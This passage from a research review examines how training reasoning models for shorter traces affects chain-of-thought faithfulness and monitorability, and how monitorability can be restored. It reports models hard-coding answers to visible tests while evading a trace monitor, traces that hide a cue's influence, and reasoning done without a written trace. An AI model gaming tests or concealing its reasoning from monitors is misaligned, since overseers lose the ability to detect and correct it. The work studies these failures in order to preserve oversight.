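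Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare each trained model with the original, not with a version trained for accuracy alone. Some of the changes may therefore come from training on competition mathematics rather than from length pressure. The two researchers who repeated the keyword test had this comparison because they also trained Qwen3-4B for accuracy alone (α = 0).

### Less consistent answers

Much of the drop in faithfulness scores came from models giving different answers to the same question across runs, rather than from the content of their traces. If a model answers "yes" in six of ten runs, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation.

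Suppose, for example, that the predictors are right 70% of the time without the trace, and that the trace always lets them work out the model's usual answer. If the model always gives that answer, the score is 100%. If it gives that answer only 85% of the time, the score for the same trace is (85 − 70)/(100 − 70), or 50%.

To measure this limit, the team sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common one. The limit was 64% to 73% for the original models. For the L1 version of Olmo3-7B at 3,000 tokens, it fell from 73% to 47%. The team estimated that the drop in this limit explained more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell significantly. Across all 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

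The diabetes task provides an example of inconsistency. The original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, at 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

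Whether this counts as unfaithfulness depends on what the reader uses the trace for. Each trace might accurately describe how the model reached that answer, even if the model weighs the same facts differently from run to run. But a doctor who used one trace to learn how the model generally handles prediabetic patients would be misled.

Training also made some models more consistent. On a task about whether bank customers will accept an offer, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its faithfulness score by about 20 points. An effect on one task may not hold on another.

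The traces themselves caused a smaller part of the loss. When the model's answer to the second case differed from its answer to the first, even the original models' traces lowered prediction accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In one example, two patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for one and medium for the other. The original Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Its trace for the first dismissed genetic risk and relied on glucose instead, so all three predictors wrongly expected another "no". Without the trace, all three had correctly predicted "yes". After length training, traces lowered accuracy on such cases by a further 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15 settings. These cases matter for oversight because they depend on facts that change the model's decision.

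### Detecting sycophancy and misleading medical cues

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues add a cue to the prompt and check whether a monitor that reads only the trace can tell when the cue affected the answer. One set of cues tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model gives advice on a question such as whether a tax credit is sound policy, and the prompt reveals the user's views, either in a short profile or indirectly through emails or browsing history. The other set of cues consists of sentences added to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option.

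Some models would have given the cued answer anyway, so the score allows for this. Let p₁ be the share of cued answers with the cue and p₀ the share without it. At least a share

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the cued answers must then be due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share f of them, its score is

min(1, f/R) × √(s₀ × s₁),

where s₀ is the share of responses it correctly leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and s₁ is the same share when there is a cue but the model gives another answer. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. R is then two thirds. A monitor that flags half of the cued answers, and wrongly flags 10% of the responses in each comparison group, scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

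Sycophancy remained easy to detect. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it, possibly because giving advice requires taking the user's views into account.

Medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with L1 at 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened the traces than on their final length. After L1 training at 512 tokens, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Developers therefore can't keep models monitorable just by setting the same minimum number of tokens for all of them.

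The compressed traces hid the cue's influence in different ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified the trace as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as support for a clinical argument, for example by writing that colleagues had correctly identified a condition. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword count would classify these traces as faithful, but the monitor's instructions exclude cues that the model uses only to confirm an answer it has already reached.

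Some models also became easier to mislead. For Qwen3-4B at 512 tokens, the claim about colleagues raised the probability of the cued answer by 31 percentage points, compared with 21 before training, and the model's traces revealed this influence less often. Sycophancy did not increase noticeably in any trained model.

A model can acknowledge any of these influences in a sentence, so they are a fairly easy test for a short trace. The team also considered tasks in which an agent pursues a hidden goal over many steps, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete them reliably enough to test.

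### Penalties on word counts and fixed limits

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, *Reasoning under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. However, the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple counter treats a whole phrase as one word. A monitorability score alone would not show that the reasoning had become harder for English-speaking overseers to read.

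Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* that length penalties would reduce monitorability. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann's team confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing traces above a fixed length. These results show that the effect can happen, but give little indication of how large it would be in a model that solves ordinary problems.

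### Efficiency and faithfulness as separate quantities

A reasoning trace can include a detour and still report it faithfully. Based on this observation, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) proposes a measure that separates faithfulness from efficiency, and efficiency from length.

They first have a language model draw a graph of the trace, with an arrow to each step from the earlier steps that logically support it. Steps with no path to the final answer count as detours. They then measure how strongly the model's prediction of each step depends on the earlier text. They remove everything except the supporting steps to see how much the prediction relied on other text, then remove the supporting steps as well to see how much it relied on them. They measure both amounts in units of information, as in the theory of ideal monitors.

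Suppose the total dependence in a trace is 10 units, divided as follows.

| | Steps that lead to the answer | Detours |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on supporting steps | 6 | 2 |
| Dependence on other earlier text | 1 | 1 |

Unfaithfulness is the share of dependence that the written logic doesn't explain, here 2/10, or 20%. Inefficiency is the share in detours, here 3/10, or 30%. If the model drops the detours and nothing else changes, inefficiency falls to zero and unfaithfulness falls to 1/7, or 14%. But if the written logic had explained all 3 units of dependence in the detours, unfaithfulness would have started at 10% and risen to 14%. Cutting detours can therefore raise or lower this measure of unfaithfulness.

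The team checked the measure by giving conventional models their own earlier answers, with an expert's endorsement and an instruction not to mention them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one mathematics benchmark and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder one. Unfaithfulness over the whole trace did not rise. The measure detects hidden help at the step where the model uses it, but the changes are small, and a score averaged over the whole trace can miss them.

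Neither quantity was consistently related to whether answers were correct, so accuracy can't be used as a measure of either. However, unfaithfulness at the final answer was associated with uncertainty about that answer. This fits the finding that less consistent models got lower faithfulness scores, although the two studies defined faithfulness differently and tested different models.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct solutions after removing the detours. Inefficiency on the MATH benchmark was 10.0%, compared with 16.8% after ordinary training on correct solutions, but responses were only 5% shorter. A version that also trained for faithfulness reduced unfaithfulness from 19.8% to 18.3%, but that difference is less than two standard errors, and the model scored 17.3% before any of this training. Accuracy didn't fall. The experiment shows that developers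 can target detours directly, but it provides little evidence about traces that are 70% shorter.

In *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, Khullar and Panda use the word "faithful" differently. They argue that traces with backtracking do not faithfully represent the minimal computation a task requires, and they target internal directions associated with the inefficiency. By that standard, a trace that accurately records unnecessary steps is unfaithful, whereas by Liu and colleagues' standard it is faithful but inefficient. An overseer who wants to know what the model did needs a record of those steps too.

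### Why the results differ

The table lists the tests whose training method and measure are both clear. It gives the results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues separately for each method or cue.

| Study | Models | Training | Shortening | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, later version | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B | Penalty relative to other correct answers | Up to 57% (7B, MATH500) | Keywords from the hint | Falls |
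| Replication by two researchers | Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Same reward | Up to 85% (Qwen3-4B) | Trace attributes the answer to the hint | Rises |
| NeuronFeed | Qwen3-4B and 14B | Target lengths | Strongest at the shortest target | Monitor detects the hint | Falls by 12 and 20 points |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B | ThinkPrune | 29% (Olmo3-7B), 42% (Qwen3-8B) | Predicting other answers | Lower in 1 of 3 models |
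| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Same | Kimi's reward | 65% (Qwen3-8B), 75% (Qwen3-4B) | Predicting other answers | Higher in 1, lower in 2 |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Same | L1 | About 70% (Olmo3-7B) | Predicting other answers | Lower in 8 of 9 settings |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Same | All three methods | Up to 70% | Monitor detects sycophancy | At most 0.08 lower |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Same | All three methods | Greatest with L1 at 512 tokens | Monitor detects a medical cue | Usually up to 0.1 lower; over 0.2 with L1 at 512 tokens |
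| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Solutions without detours, plus training for faithfulness | 4% | Dependence the written logic doesn't explain | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |

The keyword test and its replication reached opposite results on the same models, so the choice of measure explains their disagreement. It doesn't explain why the replication found an improvement under heavy compression while Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a loss. The monitor for medical cues is about as strict as the replication's judge, and both reject a passing mention of the hint.

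The kind of length pressure may account for this difference. The two clearest losses in detecting a planted cue came from training towards a target length. The replication's reward and Kimi's instead compare correct rollouts with each other, and Kimi's usually reduced monitorability only a little. A model that has to fit its reasoning into 512 tokens may drop the acknowledgment of the cue along with steps it needs. The L1 models also lost accuracy, which suggests that they did drop needed steps. But the studies also differ in their questions, hints and training data. Separating these causes would require training one model to the same length with each reward, training another version for accuracy alone, and giving them all the same hints.

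The results also don't carry over directly to steering or early stopping. Much of the faithfulness loss after training came from less consistent answers, and early stopping might make answers inconsistent for a different reason, by forcing the model to answer before it has reached a conclusion. Repeating each question ten times with and without the intervention would measure the change in consistency.

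## Experiments that restore monitorability to shortened traces

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces usually reveal more. If a short trace reveals little only because it is short, the only remedy is to let the model write more. Researchers can test this by taking a model trained for brevity and retraining it to write more informative traces. If monitorability returns while most of the token saving remains, length alone doesn't determine how much a trace reveals. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, describes restoring monitorability through such retraining.

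### The damage from training for brevity

The team trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for 200 steps on science questions from GPQA, using the selective length penalty of Li, Duo and colleagues. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then graded each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility, following the instructions of Emmons and colleagues. The monitorability score of a trace is the geometric mean of the two grades. For example, a trace with a coverage of 2 and a legibility of 4 scores √(2 × 4), or 2.83.

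On GPQA-Diamond, the median trace shrank from 881 tokens to 261, and the mean score fell from 3.794 to 3.480. That is a small loss on a scale of 0 to 4, equivalent to about one trace in three losing a point. Most of the loss was in coverage, which fell from 3.670 to 3.235. When each question was scored by the worst of its four traces, the average fell further, from 3.639 to 3.141.

Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME and from 50.4% to 44.3% on GPQA-Diamond, although the team calls the effect slight. The penalty evidently removed some reasoning that the model needed, and part of the repair may be putting it back.

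### Rewarding traces that predict their own output

The repair rewards mutual information between the trace and the output, which measures how much better the output can be predicted from the prompt and trace together than from the prompt alone. It uses no correct answers, examples of misbehaviour or monitor. Anwar and colleagues had earlier used this reward, alongside others, to keep traces informative during training against a monitor.

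1. The model writes n rollouts for the same prompt x, each with a trace zᵢ and an output oᵢ.
2. Software computes how probable the model finds each output after each of the n traces.
3. Each trace earns a reward for making its own output more probable than the traces in the group do on average:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

Here π is the model's probability and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output.

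Suppose the prompt asks for 347 × 286, and two rollouts both end with 99,242, counted here as one token. The first trace works out the partial products, and the model then gives 99,242 a probability of 0.9. The second trace contains only "I will multiply these", and the model then gives 99,242 a probability of 0.3. The two probabilities average 0.6, so the first trace scores ln(0.9/0.6), or +0.41, and the second scores ln(0.3/0.6), or −0.69. Training makes traces like the first more likely.

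The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a slip in the first trace had led to 99,142 with a probability of 0.9, and the second trace gave that number a probability of 0.1. The first trace would then have earned +0.59, more than it did for the right answer.

The reward also doesn't increase when a trace states facts that make no difference to the output. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the answer 408 is almost certain whether or not the trace mentions the colleague's note, so the reward is about zero in both cases. It therefore gives the model no incentive to disclose that it relied on the note.

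The average reward could rise just because already informative traces improve further. To prevent this, the software caps rewards at the 75th percentile of each group, which concentrates training on the less informative traces.

The model could also earn more by inventing a private code, such as writing "river" whenever it is about to answer 99,242. The team discourages this by limiting how much the outputs that follow a given trace can change. With q as the output probabilities before the repair and p as those during it, the limit is

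Σ p(o)²/q(o) − 1 ≤ ε.

If the probabilities of two possible answers move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the left side is 0.11. If they move to 0.5 and 0.5, it is 1.78, which exceeds the larger of the two limits the team tried, ε = 1. The model can still change which traces it writes. When the team removed the limit, average trace length on GPQA-Diamond grew from 515 tokens to 1,931, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, and monitorability also fell.

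### How much of the loss came back

With ε = 1, the repair lengthened the median GPQA-Diamond trace from 261 tokens to 384 and raised the monitorability score from 3.480 to 3.657. It kept (881 − 384)/(881 − 261), or 80.2%, of the token saving and recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects, it kept 82.2% of the saving and recovered 42.4% of the loss. On AIME, it kept 72.5% and recovered 23.6%. Accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points on the three benchmarks but stayed below its original level.

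A developer could also recover some monitorability by stopping the brevity training earlier or rewarding longer traces. The table gives the mean score and median trace length for each option.

| Version | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.794, 881 tokens | 3.958, 258 tokens | 3.869, 2,646 tokens |
| 100 steps of brevity training | 3.617, 367 tokens | 3.910, 115 tokens | 3.734, 1,583 tokens |
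| 200 steps | 3.480, 261 tokens | 3.872, 89 tokens | 3.628, 1,255 tokens |
| 200 steps, then repair | 3.657, 384 tokens | 3.908, 119 tokens | 3.685, 1,637 tokens |
| 200 steps, then a reward for length | 3.702 | 3.934, 180 tokens | 3.797, 2,037 tokens |

Stopping compression after 100 steps works about as well as compressing the model fully and then repairing it. At similar lengths, the repaired model scores slightly higher than the 100-step model on GPQA-Diamond, the same on MMLU-Pro and lower on AIME. The repaired models generally lie above a straight line between the original and the fully compressed model, which is the team's baseline for judging them. But the 100-step model also lies above that line, because those steps removed most of the tokens but only a little over half of the monitorability.

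The reward for length added 0.01 per trace token to the reward for correct answers. It produced higher scores than the repair on all three benchmarks, but with longer traces. On GPQA-Diamond they averaged 754 tokens, compared with 515 after the repair. Most of the repair's gains on these benchmarks could therefore come from letting the model write down more steps.

One comparison does favour the repair. Among GPQA-Diamond traces of 202 to 442 tokens, the repaired models scored 3.50 and the unrepaired one 3.40. This 0.10 difference is more than half of the overall gain of 0.18, although traces within this range may still differ in length or come from different questions.

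### What the judge's scores measure

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same traces and found nearly the same improvement as GPT-5.6-Luna, between 0.18 and 0.19 points, so the gain doesn't depend on a single judge. The absolute scores are less stable. In a separate comparison of training objectives, what appears to be the same repaired model scored 3.465, lower than the unrepaired model in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is as large as the gain from the repair.

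Emmons and colleagues checked that scores drop when someone removes paragraphs from a trace or garbles its language. These checks show that a judge notices serious damage, but they don't establish what a difference of a tenth of a point means to a human reader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish legibility scores from a grader calibrated against human ratings, which would help readers interpret such differences.

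Emmons and colleagues grade only traces from tasks the model solved, partly because a model confused by a hard task may write a muddled trace, which would lower a score meant to measure transparency. The repair study graded every trace, including those for the GPQA-Diamond questions the model got wrong, which were about half of the set. Some of the measured loss and recovery of monitorability may therefore reflect changes in the model's ability to answer the questions.

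A coverage grade also doesn't measure whether the trace discloses what influenced the model, and the team didn't plant hints in its tests of the shortened traces. Its results therefore don't show whether the repair would restore the mentions of medical cues that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found missing after heavy compression.

### Better traces without more text

The team separated the effects of information and length more clearly in other experiments, although these didn't use a length penalty to make the traces less monitorable. Instead, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass the visible tests of programming problems while evading a monitor that read its traces. The model learned to write programs that pass only those tests, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. After the repair, the monitor caught 37.4% and falsely flagged 3.9% of the other programs. A control model rewarded for length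 averaged 233 tokens per trace, close to the repaired model's 237, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating programs.

One problem is to write a function that converts degrees to radians, and its visible tests use 90 and 60 degrees. Both before and after the repair, the model wrote a program that returns stored answers for those two inputs. The trace from before the repair describes the general formula, while the later trace describes a program that handles only these specific cases. The repair also reduced the share of cheating programs from 86.3% to 26.6%.

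The same training can also make undamaged traces more informative without making them longer. The team's clearest evidence comes from applying it to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a monitor predicted from part of the trace whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while average trace length fell from 482 tokens to 429. Among partial traces that led to safe responses, the share containing a plan to comply with the request fell from 69% to 24%.

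### Informative traces and causal ones

A trace can predict an answer without having helped to produce it. If the network has computed the answer before writing the trace, a trace that only states the answer gets as much credit as one that derives it. After the repair, 15% of GPQA-Diamond traces contained a full copy of the final response, up from 2%. Removing the copies hardly changed the judge's scores, so copying doesn't explain the gain, but other added text could also have played no part in producing the answer.

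In one MMLU-Pro example, the compressed and repaired models both correctly choose the statement that neural networks can mix activation functions. The compressed trace just calls the other statements false, while the repaired trace gives a reason for rejecting most of them. The reader learns more from the repaired trace, but the model may have reached its choice without using those reasons.

To find text that affects the answer, the team cut each GPQA-Diamond trace at every eighth sentence and sampled 32 continuations from each point. They counted a passage as consequential if it changed the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 41.9% of the original model's traces had at least one such passage. Brevity training reduced the share to 37.4%, and the repair returned it to 41.9%, but this difference is nine of 198 traces and could easily be chance.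 With the reward for length, the share was 43.9%.

The programming experiment provides better evidence of a causal link. The unrepaired model wrote fully correct programs for 47.6% of problems when given the repaired model's traces, compared with 12.0% when given its own. Most of the improvement therefore came from the traces.

### Training the answer to go through the trace

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to stop the model from learning to bypass its trace, rather than rewarding informative traces. They set three requirements: the trace must be enough to predict the answer, the prompt must add no further information about the answer once the trace is known, and changing the trace must change the answer. A hint that alters the answer without appearing in the trace violates the second requirement.

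Their methods change only how training updates the weights, not the rollouts or rewards. They tested these methods on Gemma 3 models that had to fix faulty programs and received a reward for passing visible tests. The table shows how often the models that cheated wrote the cheating code in their traces.

| Method | Change to the update | Cheating visible in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | Almost never |
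| Update mask | Answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt | Much more often |
| Gradient mask | They can attend to it, but training doesn't reinforce those connections | Almost never |
| CoT Gradient | Only trace tokens directly contribute to weight changes | Much more often, and most steadily |
| FACT | Training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that the model relies on it less | Much more often |

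All the models still learned to cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests. They passed nearly all of those tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. The successful methods only made the cheating easier to see.

The team also trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. All four methods increased the share of traces that contained the guessed number. This is weak evidence, because when the guess is right, a trace that only does the arithmetic also contains that number. A better test changed the number in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, the prompt's influence increasingly outweighed the trace's. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace influenced the answer about as much as the prompt did, or more.

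CoT Gradient also helped when hints appeared only in the test. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems, then tested it with wrong hints. The model's explicit acknowledgments of the hint held steady during training with CoT Gradient but declined during ordinary training. The two training methods produced models that followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without hints.

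Jia and colleagues did not penalise length in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the methods would keep a shortened trace monitorable. Their second requirement may conflict with brevity, because the trace has to repeat every fact from the prompt that the answer depends on. The requirement may also be stricter than necessary for monitoring. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that more monitorable models attend more to the prompt when writing both the trace and the answer, and often attend less to the trace when answering. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, but the result suggests that a trace can be useful to a monitor even when the answer also draws directly on the prompt.

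## Tests for reasoning that leaves no written trace

When a step disappears from a trace, the model may have stopped doing it, or may now do it inside the forward passes. Researchers can't tell which from the trace alone, so they measure what models can do without a trace, test whether written steps affect the answer, and train models to answer without writing steps.

### The no-CoT time horizon

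In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff ask how hard a task can be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. They and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in this study, which is also reported in *Think Fast* (2026). The 43 benchmarks include mathematics, programming, tool use, and questions about scheming and hidden messages. Prompts and limits on the output format stopped the models from writing out any reasoning before they answered, and many answers were a single token. This is much stricter than NoThinking, which leaves the model free to write out a solution.

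The team rated each question by how long a person needs for it with a calculator, pencil and paper. It had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate, which one can write as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^a).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts, and a is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of h = 4 minutes and a = 0.5, a model solves 67% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 33% of sixteen-minute tasks. The model therefore still fails some tasks that are shorter than its horizon.

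GPT-5.5 had an estimated horizon of about 3 minutes (95% interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes). The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days).

The team also rated each question by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it in eight attempts. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. That horizon doubled every 437 days. The measure doesn't require guesses about human speed, but like Lee and colleagues' token complexity, it depends on which model writes the tokens.

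Ward and colleagues measure how much reasoning models can do without writing it down, which may be more than they actually leave out, since some models write out reasoning they don't need. Some benchmarks also test recall, which takes little reasoning, so the results may overstate how much models can reason unwritten. However, forced short answers are unnatural for reasoning models, which may lower their scores. The team thinks three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans.

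### GPT-6 Astra and the forecast for 2028

If the trend had continued, the horizon would have reached about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed 7 minutes in 2026. Members of the team ran it on 37 of the benchmarks and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, often by a wide margin.

| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
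|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

These scores are firmer evidence than any single horizon for Astra, because the method for estimating horizons failed on this model. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks on which it clearly fails. On the 31 benchmarks with single-token answers, the fitted curve falls only from 80% success on one-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of two and a half hours. The curve is so flat that small changes in the data move the horizon by hours.

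To get a usable number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This gave a horizon of about 19 minutes. At the earlier pace, going from 3 minutes to 19 would have taken 2.7 years. Dropping the benchmarks on which Astra had scored close to the maximum gave 9 minutes. The researchers judge that the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

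The assumption of zero is hard to defend because nobody has tested Astra on such tasks, and it might solve some of the two-hour ones. With a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks, the estimate rises to 1.6 hours. It may be better to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon across all tasks, since the estimates on individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to over two hours.

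The AI Security Institute's estimate covers only mathematics. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the Institute that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Institute found that Astra, without written working, solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the Institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. The estimate for Astra roughly agrees with the other researchers' result for competition mathematics, which is 24 minutes with an interval of 17 to 41.

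The lookup benchmark connects most directly to the theory. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. If it can do ten in one pass, it has to write only one name in the example of the 12 managers. A network could reach the tenth manager in about four rounds, rather than ten layers in a row, by combining lookups in pairs, as in the example of adding 1,024 numbers.

### What raises no-CoT capability

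OpenAI found that no-CoT capability improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its natural logarithm is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

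Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code fell by about 2% a year until February 2026 and about 14% a year afterwards (0.022 and 0.156 a year in log-perplexity). The faster decline is consistent with Astra's jump in no-CoT scores. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT scores are strongly correlated, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

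Perplexity probably isn't the whole explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Ward and colleagues' trend of yearly doubling covers the same period. Either something else raised no-CoT capability in those years, or the fitted line hides a period of slower growth. If lower perplexity does raise no-CoT capability, pretraining would tend to make oversight harder, because it aims to lower perplexity.

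Architecture also affects how many serial steps a model can take in one pass. The press has reported that Astra uses looping, in which the network runs its state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This adds serial steps without adding weights. But in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, much of the improvement since GPT-4 probably comes from better use of the available depth rather than from added depth.

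A model that can reason without writing may still write by default. OpenAI therefore also studied controllability, a model's ability to determine what goes into its trace, and found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase it. The Institute tested this by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models do this better than earlier ones but still have difficulty sustaining it over very long traces. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted. OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on them it expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

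### Cutting the trace and reading the answer early

No-CoT tests measure what a model can do when forced to answer without a written trace, but they don't show whether it needed a particular trace. The oldest way to test that is to cut the trace short. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated the traces of conventional models at different points, made the models answer, and counted how often the answer differed from the one after the full trace. The share varied greatly between tasks, and where the answer almost never changed, the models apparently hadn't needed the text.

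A truncation test can change the model's answer by interrupting its reasoning. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the activations without interrupting the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final choice from its activations partway through the trace, and found that models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing. On one multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model was very confident of its final answer from the first step, yet wrote that it needed to recall the term. The paper calls such text performative.

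The probes for DeepSeek-R1 were well calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, so when a probe gives an answer a probability of 95%, the model ends on that answer about 95% of the time. This helps to estimate how much the remaining text can matter. Among 1,000 traces in which a probe gives an answer that probability, the model will end on a different one in about 50. In the other 950 or so, the remaining text does not change the choice, though it may confirm it.

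Developers can use such a probe to stop a trace early, and they would lose little on questions like the one about the "New World Order". Stopping early might even help an overseer, since the deleted sentence described a search that seems not to have taken place. But a single pass is good at recognising the right option among four, so finding the answer early on an exam question is no reason to expect the same on a long calculation.

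### Filler tokens

When cutting a trace lowers accuracy, the cause may be the lost computation rather than the lost content. Every token gives the network another position at which to compute, regardless of the token's meaning. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, such as dots or a row of numbers.

Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use dots to solve artificial problems they couldn't otherwise solve, though only with specially designed training data. In 2025 Greenblatt found that recent language models did better on mathematics problems with filler, without such training. The researchers who tested Astra added the numbers 1 to N after the question. On competition mathematics, adding 10 numbers raised its score by 2 points, 100 by 9.5 points and 500 by 12.4 points, from a baseline of 77%. Adding 1,000 numbers gave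 no larger gain than 500. On GPQA-Diamond, 500 numbers added less than 4 points, and on a test of strategic scheming, 10 numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

The levelling-off is roughly what He and colleagues' theorem about filler predicts. Studies of shortening could also use filler as a control, matched in length to the trace. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with no trace, 70% with 500 tokens of filler, and 90% with its own 500-token trace. Then 10 of the 30 points gained may come from the extra positions, and only the other 20 are evidence that the content of the trace helped.

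The 10 points also matter to an overseer because they reflect computation that happens while the model processes text irrelevant to the problem. A harmless-looking passage therefore doesn't prove that the network is idle.

### Training written steps away

In 2024 Deng and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to reason without writing out the steps. They first trained a model to write out the steps of a multiplication, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. A small GPT-2 model trained this way multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Ordinary training on only questions and answers failed beyond four digits.

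This is one narrow task, and the training started with the full set of correct steps. S3-CoT and most length penalties also shorten traces gradually, but it is unknown whether they have the same effect on the network. A model can satisfy a length penalty by dropping repetition, which is easier than learning to multiply without writing out the steps.

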